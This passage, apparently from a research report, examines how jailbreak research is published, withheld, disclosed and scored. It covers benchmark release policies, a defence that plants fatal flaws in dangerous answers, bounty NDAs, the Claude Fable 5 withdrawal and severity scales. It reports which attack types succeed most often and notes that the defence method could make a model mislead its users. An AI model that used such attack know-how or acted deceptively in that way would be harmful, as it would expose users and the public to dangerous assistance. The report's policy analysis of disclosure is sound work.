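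| Subject | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification and average results for broad categories | Names of the attacks used, finished prompts and code |
| Judging | Scoring rubric, rules for counting a violation, error rates | The judge models, their instructions and settings |
| Tested models | Names, overall grades, and the change in safety under attack | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
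| Types of harm | Results averaged over all eight models | The models' answers and the human labels |

All the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports or community submissions, so a determined attacker could find the techniques elsewhere. The secret files mainly add tested settings. For each attack, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 requests against three models and kept the most successful. The public results also give attackers some guidance, since they show that role play and ready-made templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules and small changes to the text. Withholding the names of the attacks probably does more to stop developers from training against the test than to stop misuse.

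Maple and colleagues took particular care with two types of harm, considering in both cases who could use the results. Weapons that kill indiscriminately could cause catastrophic harm, and specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to building them. They therefore expect never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average across all tested models. They expect to publish more in future on child sexual exploitation, although it is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

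A member organisation suggested that MLCommons should publish results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons could not provide them in version 1.0, so it withheld each model's results for every type of harm. Part of the problem was the small samples. Without an attack, 7 of 192 answers to weapons requests (3.65%) were unsafe. Each of the eight models gave only 24 of the 192 answers, so one more unsafe answer would raise a model's rate by about 4 percentage points.

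The judge's errors are a bigger problem. Measured against human labels, the automatic judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It evidently raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's answers, because at that rate even a perfectly safe model would seem to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time, and the average under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled answers may have been harder to assess. MLCommons published both figures, so readers can see the mismatch, but they can't explain it without access to the answers and the judge.

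### Review by trusted auditors

Authorised auditors and researchers can examine the evidence that MLCommons withholds, but Maple and colleagues report only one outside check so far, a member organisation's review of the attack implementations. They also suggest confidential appendices and timestamped submissions, which would let researchers prove later what they had found without publishing it right away.

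One error shows why this kind of review matters. After running the tests, the team realised that one attack had used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and a version of that model was also among the eight being tested. This may have made that model look weaker than it is. The team disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. An auditor could repeat the calculation and look for similar overlaps, which outsiders cannot do because they do not know which attack it was.

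The value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence and skill, and the public has to trust a conclusion it can't check.

### A defence published without its data

*Fool's Gold*, from August 2026, divides its material differently because it describes a defence. Russinovich assumes that people will edit an open-weight model until it stops refusing. The defence trains the model beforehand so that the edited version answers dangerous requests fluently but gets a critical detail wrong. It met the study's targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, between 51% and 90% of the edited models' answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw that an automatic judge rated as fatal to the procedure. These rates were 27 to 84 percentage points higher than for the same models without the defence.

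Russinovich's release policy makes public the training and testing code, each model's settings and the judge's numerical verdicts. It withholds the false answers used in training, the dangerous text drawn from the models, and the models themselves, both defended and edited. Vetted researchers can request the full scoring rubric and worked examples. The public files also include hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. A researcher who later receives a withheld file can recompute its hash and compare it with the public one to confirm that the file hasn't changed.

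Russinovich withheld the false answers, even though following them should fail, because they still contain parts of real procedures and a failed procedure can still be harmful. Of 1,408 false answers written for training, 8.8% might have made the procedure more dangerous. Replacing sensitive details with wrong ones is therefore not a reliable way to redact them.

Russinovich acknowledges that the public code alone will not reproduce the training runs. Outsiders can recompute the averages from the judge's verdicts, but they can't check whether those verdicts are right. An expert who reviewed a sample of answers without seeing the verdicts confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but also found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers the judge had passed. Correcting for these errors cut the estimated benefit of the defence roughly in half, though it remained positive. Someone working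 only from the public numbers would have arrived at the larger estimate.

Outsiders could still test the idea, but only because the dangerous requests came from safety benchmarks that other researchers had published openly, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Another group could collect a similar set and run the code. Training one defended model with 31 billion parameters took about 30 hours. Someone with bad intentions could also use the method to build a model that misleads its users under certain conditions. Russinovich acknowledges this danger and publishes methods for detecting such behaviour alongside the training code.

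### Who counts as trusted

Critics of trusted access can object that it favours established institutions. An owner who has to judge strangers will find it easiest to approve people from well-known universities and companies, so independent researchers, small firms and people in countries where the owner has no contacts are more likely to wait or be refused. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* lists gated repositories among the reasons much open data remains hard to use.

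The MLCommons benchmark gives the objection some support. Its authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, and two of the eight tested models are Google's. The only reported reviewer of the attack code is a member organisation, and Maple and colleagues do not explain how an outsider can apply. Yet developers of small models may have the most to learn from the withheld material, because small models lost the most safety under attack.

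MLCommons reduced the scope for favouritism in one respect by using a published rule to choose the models. It ranked eligible models by downloads over the previous month and allowed at most one per company in each of two size classes. Anyone can check such a rule without seeing the prompts. Owners could handle access requests the same way, by publishing their criteria, setting a deadline for replies and reporting how many applications they reject and why.

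MLCommons also plans to offer the jailbreak benchmark as a service to make such tests available to more people. The host can screen applicants by asking for proof that they control the model being tested, which a two-person company can supply as easily as a large one. An owner who hands over files has no equally good way to screen applicants. Checking an applicant's employer is easy but excludes independent researchers, while accepting a stated purpose lets them in but also admits anyone willing to lie.

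Restricting access seems less unfair if people who are refused can rebuild much of the material from published descriptions, as Fang and colleagues' AI agents did for 30 attacks. But attackers can do the same, which also makes the restriction seem less useful. This reasoning applies best to collections of well-known jailbreaks. A trained attacker model's weights take more computing power and skill to recreate, so restricting them is more likely to hinder misuse but also to leave small defenders without an alternative.

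## Where can an attack be reported, and what do publication rules require?

Researchers can choose when to publish an attack as well as who may see it. Under coordinated disclosure, they tell the affected developer first and publish after the agreed time to fix the problem. Software companies have worked this way for decades. AI companies apply the practice to jailbreaks unevenly, and some do not accept jailbreak reports at all.

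### How software disclosure works

Someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately, the maker writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details after an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the embargo traditionally lasted a few months, and the finder could still warn other affected companies privately during that time. Anthropic sets shorter limits for flaws it finds in other organisations' software. Unless there is a compelling security reason to wait, it aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out. A deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, because the finder will usually publish the details even without a patch.

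A flaw that affects several products can be reported to a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, which has handled such reports since 1988. The center arranges fixes with the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

### Why jailbreaks fit badly

It is hard to say when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes retraining a filter to block one reported technique. The new filter stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A developer can therefore close a report while similar attacks still work.

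A jailbreak may affect several companies. Longpre and Appel (2025) observed in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a flaw to only one of the affected developers, or to none. Anthropic, in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), asks finders to report separately to each affected organisation, so finders have to work out which organisations are affected and how to contact them.

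An embargo helps least with open-weight models, because the maker cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. It only gives the maker time to improve the next version and hosting companies time to add filters.

An automated attacker can find new prompts after the developer has blocked the reported ones. To protect users fully, a group would have to delay publication until the model withstood the attacker itself, which could take a long time.

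### Bounties and their terms

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The table shows the main routes. A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays outsiders for reporting faults.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Reward | Can the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
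| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed biology test | $50,000 | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | Jailbreaks that get help with cyberattacks from Claude Fable 5 | None | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |
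| Anthropic's email address | Anyone | Any jailbreak | None stated | Unclear |

OpenAI (2026) launched a public safety bounty in March that covers several risks, including prompt injection against its agents, but not jailbreaks. It runs private campaigns for jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all five questions in a biology test, each time in a new chat and without triggering the company's moderation. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

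Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's April terms covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's weapons bounty, under which participants need the company's consent to disclose even jailbreaks it has already fixed.

A weapons jailbreak could do great harm if it became public before the repair, so an NDA makes sense until then. But these agreements continue after the repair, when there is much less reason for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The terms effectively make a research group choose between the reward and the paper, because it cannot safely publish its attack program or archive after submitting the results to such a bounty.

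Some researchers who reject the terms publish on social media instead, which gives the developer no time to prepare. Others keep the attack to themselves, as the prominent jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator did with a claimed universal jailbreak in July 2026. Keeping an attack secret prevents people from copying the prompt, but a developer that doesn't know about the weakness cannot fix it before someone else finds it.

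Anthropic's cyber programme is much closer to ordinary software disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report it to other companies in the meantime. However, the programme is unpaid and covers only one type of harm and one company's model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak. This is a little too strong in Anthropic's case. Its main bounty policy excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. Since May 2025, Anthropic (2025) has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons found on social media and other public forums. For security flaws, Anthropic promises a reply within three business days and no legal action against researchers who act in good faith. These promises may not extend to jailbreaks, which are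 outside the policy's scope. The legal promise matters because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use.

### Developers that exclude jailbreaks

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI refers people to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but the only response was an automatic reply.

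Google says it relies on the reporting buttons in its products because repairing problems such as jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint about it, but has no place to explain how the jailbreak works and gets no promise of action.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason, arguing that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both sides are partly right, because removing the underlying weakness is a long-term research problem, but a company can train a filter in days, and a report is useful for that. Google made fixes to Gemini 2.5 Pro after a disclosure by FAR.AI. But FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, has personal contacts at the large developers, and most people who find a jailbreak do not.

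The companies that accept jailbreak reports also did better in FAR.AI's July test of four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted the attacks and those from Google and SpaceXAI did not. Four models are too few to show that bounties cause better protection, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards probably also spends on bounties. A model that resists the attacks in one test may still be unsafe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

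Fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help victims prove negligence. This would explain why some reports go unanswered, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a privately reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two leading models. On June 9 it had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the US government. On June 12 the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended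 both models for everyone.

Anthropic played down the discovery in its account, published when the controls ended on June 30. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and smaller models and found that several could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

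Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, came to a similar view. According to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, she had read the Amazon paper and considered the supposed jailbreak an ordinary request to fix some code. Anthropic had given her the paper, and she said she was the only outside expert to have read it. Other outsiders could not check her reading against the paper, and neither account includes the government's assessment of the danger.

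Users went without Fable 5 for almost three weeks. The episode gives developers a reason to take reports seriously, since they can lose a product over an unresolved one. It could also make them more reluctant to put a weakness in writing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the episode explains why Anthropic opened its cyber programme to everyone while its weapons bounty stayed closed. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk.

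### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Software security has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

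- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

The scale measures marginal uplift, so a jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would presumably also score at or near 0. However, Anthropic helped write the scale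 after the dispute, so such a score is weak support for its side.

A technique that is already public gets the full discoverability score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Publishing an attack can therefore raise its severity even though the attack itself is unchanged. A public archive of tested prompts would also score high on ease of weaponization, since a user can paste them without special skill. A generator that needs many processors would score lower on ease but might score higher on breadth.

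Assessors can raise the level, for example if a repair will take a long time, but they cannot lower it. This only partly prevents a developer from playing down a finding, because the developer still chooses the four scores.

0DIN, an independent bounty that accepts jailbreaks, uses a different calculation. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 *BV* + 0.15 *BM* + 0.3 *RT* + 0.3 *FD*)

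The first two terms measure how many vendors and models the attack affects, the third how well it adapts to other subjects, and the fourth how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that scores 1 on the first three terms and 0.5 on the last gets a total of 8.5. If it worked on few vendors and models, so that *BV* and *BM* were 0.2 each, the total would fall to 5.3. The formula rewards transfer, which Anthropic's scale does not count directly. But the formula has no separate term for what an attacker could do without the jailbreak, so an attack that adds little could still score well.

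*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. The system, which may become a common standard, is modelled on the one for software flaws and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

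### Proposals for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over what each developer now does for itself. It would accept reports all year and check who is submitting them. It would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with the developers, then notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish and receive credit and a reward funded by the participating companies. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

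Until such a body exists, they ask developers to publish their grading rules and keep their programmes open all year. They would also narrow the NDAs so that a finder must keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential but can warn governments and other affected developers and, after the flaw is fixed, describe the work in general terms. Scale AI did something similar with J2, publishing the method but keeping the key prompts private.

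In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's group of 34 researchers from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a standard report form, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to take part.

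Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearing house could host shared data for training filters, so a group with a jailbreak archive could reach many developers at once without publishing the prompts. But small firms and builders of open-weight models would need access too, and they are the hardest to identify and vet. A central store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say little about attacker models, which would need a different kind of embargo.

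### What NeurIPS asks

Conferences can also influence a release, because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, where Samvelyan and colleagues presented Rainbow Teaming, has researchers state on a checklist whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have a high risk of misuse (Question 11). The guidelines suggest usage rules, restricted access or safety filters. They acknowledge that many papers need none of these, and they call only for an honest effort.

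Zheng and colleagues rebuilt five reward-trained attackers for the RedRFT benchmark and published the code. They answered "NA" in the checklist, explaining that the methods were already public and that the original papers had identified no high risk of misuse. The guidelines reserve "NA" for papers that pose no such risk, but the first reason is only about how little the release adds. The answer also overlooks an advertised benefit of the benchmark, that it makes these attackers easier to run and modify. This example shows how easily a group can pass over the question, though not how most researchers answer it. The question also mentions data and models but not code, so a researcher could reasonably think it does not apply to an attack generator.

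Other parts of the checklist encourage openness without requiring full release. Researchers must give readers a reasonable way to reproduce their results, but for a new model this can be access to a hosted copy or instructions for building a similar one. Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as in a new benchmark. Researchers can therefore withhold an attacker's weights and still satisfy the rules.

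### What the security conferences ask

The leading security conferences have stricter rules. Happe and Cito compared their 2026 ethics requirements. In the table, "conditional" means a conference requires the item only in some cases or only encourages it.

| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | ACM CCS | NDSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ethics section | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
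| Analysis of who is affected | Required | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Weighing of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Required |
| Measures to reduce harm | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | Not listed | Conditional | Not listed |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
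| Right to reject papers that do not comply | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Researchers must explain why they decided to go ahead, and must either describe how they reduced the harm or list the risks that remain. CCS refers researchers to USENIX for details. NDSS expects researchers to anticipate the harm from publishing their work as well as from doing it. None of these rules requires researchers to withhold an attack program or restrict access to it. Under the USENIX rules, a group could publish everything if it explained its decision and listed the remaining risks.

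Most papers on AI hacking agents would not have met these rules. Of the 54 that Happe and Cito audited, 37% had a separate ethics section and 56% named more than one group affected by the work. Only 17 papers included attackers among those groups. Researchers mentioned both benefits and harms in 44% of the papers, but weighed them and explained the decision to proceed in only 7%. Only two papers acknowledged that better language models would make the published program more dangerous, even though such a program improves whenever its user switches to a stronger model.

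Most of the papers predate the rules, so the audit cannot show whether the rules work. Peer review does not seem to have helped so far. Preprints discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as papers from the main publication database, although with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will change much, because researchers can satisfy most of them by discussing harm without doing anything to prevent it. They recommend that conferences ask directly how researchers release their programs and what advice they give defenders. They also want researchers to report bypassed safeguards to the model's provider. None of the nine papers that used a jailbreak mentioned doing this. Researchers would still need a provider that accepts the report, and a bounty agreement that forbids publication would prevent them from describing the jailbreak in their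 paper.
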